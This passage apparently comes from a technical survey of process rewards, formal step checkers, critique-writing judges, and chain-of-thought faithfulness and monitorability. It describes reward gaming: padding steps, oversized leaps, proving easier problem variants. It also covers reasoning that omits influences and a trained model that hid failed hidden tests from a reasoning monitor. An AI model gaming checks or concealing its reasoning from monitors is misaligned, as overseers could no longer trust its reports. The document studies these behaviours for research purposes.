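The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the paper about the trial. For each question, it writes the question's name, some reasoning and an answer from a fixed list. A program then compares the names and answers with a key. The reward is

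R = Σ (wₙ · name match + wₐ · answer match) + final-rating match,

where the sum runs over the questions and the weights wₙ and wₐ are fixed in advance. Pronesti and colleagues call this a Verifiable Process Reward Model, although it contains no trained scorer and so is not a PRM in the usual sense.

The comparison with the key is exact, but a language model wrote the key. Llama 3.1 405B was given each paper and the correct final rating, and it wrote step answers to justify that rating. Two master's students checked 20 of these annotations and found 96.7% of the answers correct. The reward is only as reliable as the model's interpretation of the papers. Because the model had the rating, it may also have produced answers that fit the rating but have little support in the paper.

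| Training reward | CochraneForest accuracy (%) | RoBBR Cochrane accuracy (%) | RoBBR Non-Cochrane accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.9 | 35.8 | 36.4 |
| Final rating only | 81.5 | 63.1 | 56.8 |
| Final rating and steps | 87.9 | 65.2 | 60.7 |

The step rewards improved results on all three sets, most of all on CochraneForest, where macro-F1 also rose from 70.2 to 76.7. Most of the training cases came from a collection related to CochraneForest, so the 2- and 4-point gains on the other sets are a better guide to performance on new material.

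Learned step scores did worse. When Pronesti and colleagues replaced the key with a general model that judged each step, accuracy on CochraneForest was 78.2%, and with MedPRM, a PRM for medical reasoning, it was 76.8%. Both are below the 81.5% from the final rating alone, although the paper's discussion describes them as an improvement. The comparison favours the key because the model that wrote the key had seen the correct ratings.

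The step rewards could not replace the final-rating reward, without which accuracy fell to 40.2%. This is surprising, because correct step answers determine the rating. The policy may have failed to learn the steps, or it may have learned them but failed to apply the rule at the end. A program could avoid the second problem by calculating the rating from the policy's step answers.

With both rewards, the policy's rating matched its own step answers in 89.5% of cases, compared with 50.7% for the best of three much larger models without this training. The rating was both consistent with the steps and correct in 75.0% of cases. Even if every inconsistent rating were also correct, accuracy would be only 85.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 87.9%.

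The paper also proves that GRPO gives correct reasoning a positive advantage on average and incorrect reasoning a negative one, provided that correct reasoning earns a higher average reward. The proof does not show that the paper's reward meets this condition.

### From verdict to number

Other systems follow the same pattern. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) extracts claims from structured reasoning, compares them with known facts and adds the weighted results to the reward for the final answer. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) scores each intermediate product of an agent's work between 0 and 1 and combines that score with an outcome reward.

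All of these systems convert the checker's verdict to a number before passing it to the policy, so their advantage over a PRM is in how they calculate that number. For the shopping solution, a checker's report would identify step 2 as the error. Under PRoSFI's scheme, the policy would receive only a reward of 0.1, the same as for any other readable solution with a wrong answer. If two errors cancelled and the answer came out as 28, the reward would be 0.3, which still wouldn't show which premise was faulty.

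| Source of the number | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | A trained network's response to the text |
| PRoSFI | The answer, and whether each formula follows from its cited premises |
| Kim and Yun | Whether Lean accepts the proof, and where the first error occurs |
| Pronesti and colleagues | Whether the question names, answers and final rating match a key |

A policy can't raise any of the last three numbers by sounding more confident, whereas one of Tiwari and colleagues' policies raised its PRM reward partly through style. Under PRoSFI, a wrong answer can receive at most 0.1.

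The premise links can also be used to decide which steps receive credit. PROOF-R1 gives a step 0 if it is unreadable, 0.1 if it doesn't follow from its premises, 0.3 if it follows but fails a test of its rule or adds nothing new, and 1.0 if it passes every check. The system then subtracts from the step's score a running average for steps that use the same rule, because some rules are easier to apply than others. It assigns credit or blame for the final answer only to the steps that the answer depends on. The step "She buys 6 items" would keep the score from its own check but get no credit for the answer.

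Zhang, Mao and colleagues found that the step checks and the restriction on answer credit both helped. PROOF-R1 raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on ProverQA's hard puzzles to 44.9%, compared with 37.9% without the step checks and 41.4% without the restriction. Training mainly taught the model to justify its steps with the right rules. Across all difficulties, the share of steps that passed the rule test rose from 18.9% to 41.2%, while the share that followed from their premises rose only from 67.6% to 70.2%.

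### How a policy could exploit a checker

A strong prover can do the policy's reasoning for it. For example, the *simp* proofs could earn the full reward even when the English reasoning had little to do with them. PRoSFI makes this harder by checking several steps, but it doesn't limit how much reasoning a single step can skip. In the puzzle about Zoey and Oliver, the policy could cite both statements and give the answer in one step, and a solver would accept it.

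The limit of four dependencies restricts such leaps on larger puzzles, but a policy could get around it. With eight statements, it could join the first four with "and" in one step, join the other four in a second, and cite those two steps for the answer. All three steps would pass. PROOF-R1's rule test would reject the last step, because no single rule on its list leads from the combined statements to the solution.

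A model could also exploit the reward by adding trivial steps. PRoSFI gives no extra reward for them, since the total is at most 1.0 however many steps there are, but it doesn't penalise them either. In the comparison by Zhang, Mao and colleagues, responses averaged 646 tokens after PRoSFI training, up from 354 beforehand. Ordinary GRPO training raised the average more, to 836 tokens, so the formal checks probably didn't cause the increase.

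Rewarding each verified step separately increases the incentive to pad. PROOF-R1 guards against the simplest padding by rejecting repeated conclusions, restated premises and statements that are true whatever the facts, such as "A or not A". These steps score 0.3, and the running average that the system subtracts is never below 0.3, so they can't earn a positive advantage from the step checks. But a new, valid step scores 1.0 even if it is useless, and the average is never above 0.7, so the step always gains at least 0.3. The policy could therefore still collect rewards for deductions that the answer doesn't need, though it apparently didn't in these tests, where responses stayed at about 355 tokens.

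A checker tests whether a step is correct but doesn't measure whether it makes progress. Kim and Yun give an example from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problem was to find all functions f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The policy substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, simplified the results, and called *omega*, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic that can't solve this kind of problem. Lean accepted the substitutions and reported an error only at *omega*. *Omega* therefore received the larger penalty, although the plan had been unpromising from the start. An estimate of the chance of finishing the proof could have shown this earlier, but using one would bring back the problems of estimating value.

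The agent system in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* gives no process reward when the verifier returns nothing, which removes one incentive for empty steps. But it keeps the rewards for verified intermediate products even if the agent never submits a valid final answer. Keeping these rewards helps on long tasks where success is rare, but an agent could learn to produce work that passes the checks without finishing the task.

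The medical system leaves little room for padding because the questions are fixed, but the program does not check the reasoning between a question and its answer. If most trials in the training data used proper randomisation, a policy could answer "random" by default and invent a sentence about a computer-generated sequence. It would still usually match the key and earn the reward. The reward for each question therefore has the same weakness as an outcome reward, on a smaller scale.

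## Judges of ordinary text trained on formal labels or written critiques

PRoSFI and similar rewards require a policy that writes its steps as formulas, but most solutions are in English. Researchers can still use a checker for these solutions if it only labels steps once, to build training data. A judge trained on those labels can then read ordinary text without any translation. Some judges also explain in writing what is wrong with a step, which is more informative than a score.

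### FoVer: labels from Z3 and Isabelle

In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took their training data from tasks that are already formal. Small Llama and Qwen models wrote solutions to logic puzzles as formulas, and the Qwen model also wrote formal proofs about the answers to grade-school word problems. Z3 labelled the logic steps, and the proof assistant Isabelle labelled the proof steps. The resulting dataset, FoVer-40K, has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong.

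Suppose a puzzle gives the facts A, "if A then B" and "if B then C". Step 1 derives B from A and "if A then B", and Z3 confirms that it follows. Step 2 derives C from B and "if A then B", which is the wrong rule. Z3 finds that A and B can be true while C is false, so the step is labelled "incorrect", even though C follows from the puzzle's facts. Z3 tests each step separately, so a step that validly follows from an earlier error would be labelled "correct".

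The team then trained the same two models to label steps "correct" or "incorrect" and tested them on solutions in English. The first row of the table gives the AUROC for error detection on ProcessBench, which is the chance, in percent, that a random correct step scores higher than a random wrong one. The other rows give the accuracy of the final answers on 12 sets of problems when the judge chose among seven solutions.

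| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Llama 3.1 8B, FoVer | Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | Qwen2.5 7B, FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (AUROC) | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |
| Mathematics, 4 sets | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Logic, 2 sets | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another, 2 sets | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| General knowledge, 1 set | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
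| Timetables, tracking objects and sorting, 3 sets | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

The ProcessBench row is the best evidence that training on formulas helps a judge find errors in reasoning written in English. Gains on the other tests are mostly small, and those tests grade only final answers. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that the skill transfers because the judge answers with a single word whether the step is a formula or a sentence.

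Training on formal labels can also make a judge too strict. In one solution, x had to be a whole number, so rounding 245/45 = 5.444… to 5.44 could not affect the answer. The trained Llama judge still lowered that step's score from 1.00 to 0.68.

### LeanPRM: each sentence paired with Lean code

FoVer's judge trains on formulas and never practises on English proofs. *LeanPRM*, by Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (October 2026), gets formal labels for English sentences in four stages:

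1. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step pairs an English sentence with the Lean code that carries it out.
2. Lean compiles the code. If it reports an error, the pairing shows which sentence the error belongs to.
3. A second model call reads the proof and the error message. If only the syntax is at fault, the model gets one attempt to repair it, and the proof stays only if it then compiles. If the mathematics is wrong, the model names the first faulty step and the type of error. If the proof compiled, the model checks that the English matches the code.
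4. Every step before the first faulty one gets the label "correct". The faulty step and all later steps get the label "incorrect".

The team wanted natural mistakes, so they never showed the writer Lean's output, which would have led it to repair its mistakes or give up. For the same reason, they always prompted it for a proof and never for an error. They also removed proofs in which words such as "does not follow" revealed the faulty step.

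From about 17,800 theorems, the team obtained 10,634 labelled proofs, of which 6,370 are correct. These have 152,005 step labels, produced without human annotation. Three-quarters of the proofs from one large source are wrong, and 94% of those from the other are right, so a judge could learn to guess whether a proof is correct from the kind of theorem. To prevent this, the team repeated right or wrong proofs, whichever were rarer in each source, until the two were balanced.

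The judge, Qwen3-4B, reads only the English. It writes out its reasoning, labels every step and gives a verdict on the proof. The team trained it by GRPO with the reward

r = 0.7 · R_c · R_i + 0.3 · (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0),

where R_c is the share of correct steps that it labels correct and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. This is the formula for a proof with an error in it. For a sound proof, the first part is 0.7 if the judge accepts every step and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two shares means that a judge can't do well by giving every step the same label.

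In the shopping solution, steps 2 to 5 would all have the label "incorrect". A judge that flags only 2 × 5 = 12 gets R_c = 1 and R_i = 1/4, for a reward of 0.475. To earn the full 1.0, it must also mark "She buys 6 items" as wrong.

### LeanPRM's results

The table compares 4-billion-parameter judges trained for the same number of updates, followed by four commercial models from 2026 that received only a prompt. LeanPRM-Bench is a held-out set of 200 proofs, and a judge gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. The Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench columns show the average of a judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. The PRMBench column shows how often the judge found the first error.

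| Judge | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench (F1) | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Trained on PRM800K's human labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
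| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |

The first column favours the LeanPRM judge, because its training data and the test come from the same process and follow the same conventions. The gains of more than 9 points over the judge trained on human labels on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence, but they may not come from the Lean labels. PRM800K contains solutions to competition problems with short answers, whereas LeanPRM contains proofs. Training a judge on the same proofs with labels from a language model would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the material, but the team did not do this.

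Training on human labels still gives a ProcessBench score 8 points higher than training on Lean labels. ProcessBench's short solutions resemble those in PRM800K, which may explain part of the difference. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute most of it to a difference in rules, since Lean rejects any step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. In a longer training run, the number of solutions that the judge flagged too early rose from 158 to 379. This increase fits their explanation, but nobody has checked whether the early flags fall on true but unjustified steps.

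The commercial models are far ahead on IMO-GradingBench, which has about 33 human-graded proofs for each of 30 olympiad-level problems. The LeanPRM judge showed a modest practical gain on the same set. It chose a correct proof from 16 candidates 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K judge and 32.4% for random choice.

### Auditing Lean's labels

Lean's verdict on the code is reliable, but it is used to label the English sentence, so the label can be wrong. The team had Claude Opus 5 check proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect.

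In a second audit, the auditor checked 30 flagged steps from each of six error types. Four types concern the Lean code, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction, and the auditor judged 77% to 93% of those steps sound. The team removed every proof whose first failure was of this kind. The other two types, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds, were the most common mathematical errors, and the auditor judged 13 of the 30 steps sound in each. The team kept those proofs, and the two types account for about half of the errors in the data. The team accepts that most of these steps are probably correct and that their code failed for formal reasons.

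The auditor is a language model and may have missed real errors. But the pattern makes sense, because a proof that compiles is strong evidence for its steps, while a failure to compile may only mean that the code was bad. Label noise of this kind would also push a judge towards rejecting sound steps. Successful compilation is not conclusive either, since one training proof labelled correct contains the placeholder *sorry*.

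All four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. One of these proofs derives an inequality, defines a symbol in step 19 and stops before reaching the theorem. LeanPRM marks step 19 as incorrect because the proof is unfinished, while the commercial models accepted all 19 steps. The definition itself is valid, so the label is partly a matter of convention, but a judge that passes the proof has missed a serious gap. In another proof, which the commercial models judged correctly, the LeanPRM judge from the longer run accepted an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient, which Lean would have rejected because it requires a proof of the identity.

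### ThinkPRM: judges that write their reasons

LeanPRM's judge is a generative PRM, meaning that it writes its reasoning before it labels the steps. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Process Reward Models That Think* that this kind of judge needs very little training data. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, write critiques of solutions from PRM800K, and kept 1,000 critiques (about 8,000 step labels) whose step verdicts all matched the human labels. They then trained other reasoning models to imitate these critiques and called the result ThinkPRM.

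On ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter version of ThinkPRM beat by up to 8 points of F1 a conventional PRM built from the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM had trained only on mathematics, but when the two models chose among 32 solutions, it also led by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 on programming problems. There were only 86 physics questions, so the lead there is about seven questions.

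Most of the ability was already in the base models, but without training they judged erratically. They got stuck in loops or solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and changing a few words of the prompt could move the F1 by 3 or 4 points. The human labels helped by filtering out bad critiques. When the team ignored the step labels and kept critiques whose final verdict matched the answer, the resulting judge was much worse, even with almost twice as many examples.

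Khalifa and colleagues also describe a problem they call step label interference. Once the judge marks one step as wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps as wrong. In the shopping solution, the error in step 2 could make the judge more likely to reject "She buys 6 items", even if no labelling rule requires this.

Training a judge on written reasons doesn't always improve its accuracy. Rahman and colleagues trained two versions of their 14-billion-parameter judge, one with explanations and one with labels alone. The version with explanations scored slightly lower on ProcessBench (65.7 against 67.5), but using it as the training reward produced a policy that was on average 3.3 points more accurate than the label-only version did. A judge that has to work through each step may be harder to exploit, though the experiment doesn't test this possibility.

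All of these methods use the labels to check the judge's verdicts but not its reasons. A judge can call step 2 wrong because "notebooks cost 3 each" and still match the human label. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ProofVerifier* that this can destabilise training. They rewarded a judge of whole proofs only for the right yes-or-no verdict, which a random guess gets right half the time. Critiques with loops and abrupt conclusions therefore earned rewards too, and once they appeared, training often collapsed within 5 to 10 updates. The team added a second model that cancels the reward for garbled critiques. This model assesses only the writing, so a fluent critique with a false objection still earns the full reward when its verdict is right.

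### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the critique

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tackled false objections directly. Their verifier reads a proof in ordinary language, lists its faults and gives it a grade s′ of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or missing details) or 0 (fatally flawed). Mathematicians graded a sample of proofs, and the verifier at first earned the reward

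1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the expert's grade. If it graded a flawed proof correctly, it got the full reward even when every fault on its list was invented.

The team therefore had experts grade the critiques as well, and trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's grade. The meta-verifier's grade multiplies the verifier's reward, so a correct grade that rests on invented faults earns little or nothing. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier provided both the reward and these quality scores, so part of the rise could come from critiques that score well without being better. Fresh grades from the experts would have been a better test.

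Next, the team trained a generator, which writes a proof and then a critique of its own proof. When a model did both in one response without this training, it tended to call its proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. The reward is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m,

where s is now the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the generator's own grade and m is the meta-verifier's grade for the self-critique. (A response in the wrong format earns 0.) The table gives the reward for some typical cases, assuming m = 1 for an accurate self-critique and m = 0 for a false one.

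| Proof | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps | 0.5, with the gaps listed | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps | 1 | 0.38 |
| Fatally flawed | 0, with the real faults listed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and a still higher reward for fixing it. The reward also gives GRPO a training signal on problems the generator can't solve, because attempts that admit their flaws score higher even when every proof is fatally flawed.

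As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training data. The team automated the labelling by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier check every reported fault several times. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest grade, the proof got that grade. If it confirmed no faults in any critique, the proof got a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figures.

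For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It then rewrote the best proofs using their critiques, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The team reports that the proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that where the system failed, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

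The experts' grades make this the best evidence that a judge of ordinary text can guide a policy to write sound proofs. The grades don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed, because the team did not train a generator without it.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

*AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, takes up the same idea and measures how often judges give good reasons. Experts annotated 888 proofs written by models, reading each to the end because the first error is often trivial and the fatal one comes later. A judge had to reach the right verdict and give reasons that matched the experts' analysis. A language model checked whether the reasons matched, and it agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time.

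| Judge | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Rejected for the right reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

GPT-5.5 gave wrong or incomplete reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. It also rejected many valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or a choice of notation as a serious error. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs, but usually gave the right reasons when it rejected one.

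*AdvancedMathBench* also tests whether rewarding good reasons in training helps. Training a 35-billion-parameter model with a reward for the verdict alone gave a balanced score of 66.4, and training it with a reward that also covered the reasons gave 69.0. The score combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs and ignores the reasons, so better reasons seem to have led to slightly better verdicts. But the test had only 94 proofs, so the 2.6-point gap could be chance. Further training data, including flawed proofs that models had repaired, raised the score to 79.1. Accepting a proof only if it passed all eight separate checks raised the score to 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5.

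### What a written critique records

A step score of 0.1 for "The notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 12" leaves the reader to work out what is wrong. The instructions for judges in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) require three things for each error:

- **Location:** the exact words at fault, here "2 × 5 = 12".
- **Issue:** why they are wrong. The product is 10.
- **Impact:** how the error defeats the conclusion. The total uses the 12, and the change uses the total.

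The impact entry contains some of the premise links that a step score leaves out, at least for the steps that lead from the error to the answer. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a multi-agent system for research mathematics, goes further: when one section of a proof misuses a result from another, its reviews name both sections, showing what to revise.

A critique can also distinguish kinds of fault that a single score combines. The instructions in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) separate critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the claim may be true but the argument for it is incomplete. After a critical error, the judge must skip the steps that rely on it but still check any independent part, such as another case of the proof. In the shopping solution, such a judge would skip steps 4 and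 5 and check step 3. A dependency graph allows similar checking, but here the judge has to determine which steps depend on which.

### Why a critique is not a proof

A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the solution, but only a person or another model can assess the stated issue and its impact, which are claims in English. A second model can catch some mistakes, but not all. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), one model rewrites a proof as separate components, another looks for errors in each, and a third compares the reported errors with the original text. The third model may dismiss an error only by quoting a passage that supplies the missing reasoning. Its instructions forbid it to overrule the mathematical judgment in a reported error, so a mistaken objection to a sound step remains.

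Repeating the check helps only against mistakes that vary from one run to the next. If a judge has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw each time, and the runs are independent, all 64 runs will miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But all 64 runs will accept the flawed step if the judge always misreads it the same way. Four commercial models all mislabelled the same 26 proofs, which suggests that different models make some of the same mistakes, although some of those cases are due to LeanPRM's conventions.

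A policy can also exploit the kinds of errors a judge tends to miss. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for attempting open problems, reports that models sometimes changed the problem slightly and proved an easier version, such as by strengthening an assumption or presenting a proof of a special case as the whole theorem. The proof may be flawless, so a judge that concentrates on the steps can miss the substitution. *QED* also found that a single judge asked to check everything at once, including the problem statement, citations and logic, tended to overlook critical faults. In Lean, comparing the theorem with a trusted copy of the original statement would expose the change.

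## Whether the checked steps are the ones that produced the answer

A checker can establish that a written argument is sound, but not that the model used it to reach its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls written reasoning faithful to the extent that its steps match the model's actual reasoning.

### One proof, two routes

Suppose the prompt for the shopping problem ends with the remark "I think the change is 28". Model A ignores the remark and works out 12 for the pens, 10 for the notebooks, 22 for the total and 28 for the change. Model B copies 28 from the remark and then writes the same four lines to justify it. Lean or Z3 would accept every line from both models.

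If the remark gives 26 instead, A still answers 28. B answers 26 and needs a false line, such as 2 × 5 = 12, to get there. Soundness and faithfulness can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The model calculates 12, 10, 22 and 28 and writes this down | The model copies 28 and writes the same calculation |
| Unsound | The model miscalculates 2 × 5 as 12 and writes this down | The model copies 26 and writes 2 × 5 = 12 to reach it |

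A dependency graph has the same limit. The arrow from the notebooks to the total means that the written total depends on the notebooks' cost, but model B's computation may not contain that dependency. The graphs that Berdoz and colleagues recovered from puzzle solutions also describe only the text.

Someone who wants to rely on a theorem doesn't need to know whether the checked steps produced the answer. A valid Lean proof of the intended statement is just as reliable if the model guessed the theorem first. Mathematicians also guess results and look for the proof afterwards.

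Whether the checked steps produced the answer matters to someone who wants to predict or audit the model. For example, a policy trained to assess medical trials might rate one as low risk because it appeared in a famous journal, then fill in answers about randomisation that happen to be correct. An auditor who reads only those answers would expect the policy to catch the next badly randomised trial, but the policy may rate that trial as low risk too if it appeared in the same journal.

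### Hints and edited reasoning

Researchers can't easily read a model's computation, so they look for inconsistencies in its behaviour. In one common test, like the example above, they ask a question with and without a hint, keep the cases where the answer changed, and count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint changes 100 answers and the model mentions it in 30, the other 70 explanations omit something that influenced the answer. Some answers would have changed by chance, so researchers also need to compare repeated runs without the hint. An omission doesn't make the rest of the explanation false, since a model may use a hint to choose between two answers that it worked out.

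Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, cite earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Chen and others, as evidence that written reasoning can omit influences on the answer, leave out reward hacking and justify decisions after they are made. Reasoning models seem to do better than ordinary ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test that found QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. The test used only one set of questions and one kind of hint, which appeals to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

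Another approach is to edit the reasoning and let the model continue. *Lie to Me* describes tests that cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If someone changes 2 × 5 = 10 to 2 × 5 = 12 and the model still gives its original answer of 28, the answer may not depend on that line. But the model may instead have noticed the mistake and recalculated, as a careful reasoner would.

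Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that most such tests use simple questions, and that the tests don't separate cases where the model has to write out its reasoning from cases where it merely tends to. A model that could answer without doing so has little need to rely on the text.

### Hard problems without written working

The structure of language models gives a reason to expect their answers to depend partly on the written reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed series of layers. Information moves only forwards through these layers, so a result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it back. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a long enough chain of calculations that each depend on the last must pass through the written reasoning. This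 doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, or that it contains all the relevant reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, used mathematics problems to measure how much models can do without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

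The shopping problem and most of GSM8K are far below either limit. A recent model could have the answer to such a problem before it writes the first line, so a valid solution is weak evidence of how the model reached the answer. The result shows that models can do without written working on much harder problems than before, but not that they ignore their working when they do write it.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the wider trend. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the team had expected.

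OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies what changes monitorability, which is how well someone can identify features of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. It measures this indirectly, through how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models reason better without writing when their original training makes them better at predicting text, and some changes of architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

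This loss may be hard to avoid, because a model that gets better at predicting text will probably get better at most things. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same relationship and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures. The post also cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times. This design would allow longer calculations between written tokens, which would weaken the structural argument.

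A model that can control what it leaves out of its reasoning can write a valid argument while concealing how it reached the answer. When the Institute told models to omit particular content from their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test gave explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models omit things unprompted.

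The effect of training on models' ability to control their written reasoning is less clear. In earlier tests on two families of open-weight models, OpenAI found that control increased with model size but quickly decreased with more training after the initial stage. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase it. Both results may hold, since different kinds of training could have different effects, but the earlier one no longer supports a general expectation that more training makes written reasoning harder to control.

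### The dispute over rewarding written reasoning

Lightman and colleagues, like Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, argued for process supervision on safety grounds because it rewards reasoning that people have approved. The PRoSFI experiments support part of this argument, as they found low soundness under outcome rewards.

The objection to step-level rewards is that a policy can learn to write approved steps without using them. If a policy copies answers from hints and a judge penalises it for mentioning the hints, it could stop copying, or keep copying without mentioning them. Both changes raise the reward, and the second may be easier to learn. Korbak and colleagues, citing a 2025 OpenAI paper by Baker and others, warn that rewarding the reasoning directly may make it a less faithful account of how the model decides. A reward that depends only on the outcome favours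 text that helps produce the answer, whether or not a judge would approve of it.

Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on programming problems, rewarding it for passing visible tests and for getting past a monitor that read its reasoning. They then selected a version of the model that often failed hidden tests and concealed this in its reasoning. The monitor caught only 1.4% of the solutions that passed the visible tests by exploiting them. Because the researchers chose this version for its concealment, the result shows that such training can produce a model that hides misbehaviour, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

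Training can also remove information from the reasoning text even when it doesn't evaluate the text's content. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. A judge model gave the reasoning two scores from 0 to 4, one for how completely it covered the steps to the answer and one for how easily a person could follow it, and the researchers combined them.

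| Problems | Before | After 100 training steps | After 200 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The losses are small, and the scores come from a text-only language model. Still, the scores fell on all three sets, and a developer who only wanted to save computing time would have had no reason to look for a drop.

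Neither experiment rewarded valid steps, so neither shows that PRMs or checkers make reasoning less faithful. Korbak and colleagues say that process supervision might make models reason more safely and could help with tasks whose results are hard to judge. They suggest that a large improvement in a model's behaviour could justify a small loss of monitorability.

It is also possible to reward the link between reasoning and output directly. For each problem, Anwar and colleagues sample n pairs of reasoning z and output o, and reward pair i by

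rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ],

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other samples' reasoning.

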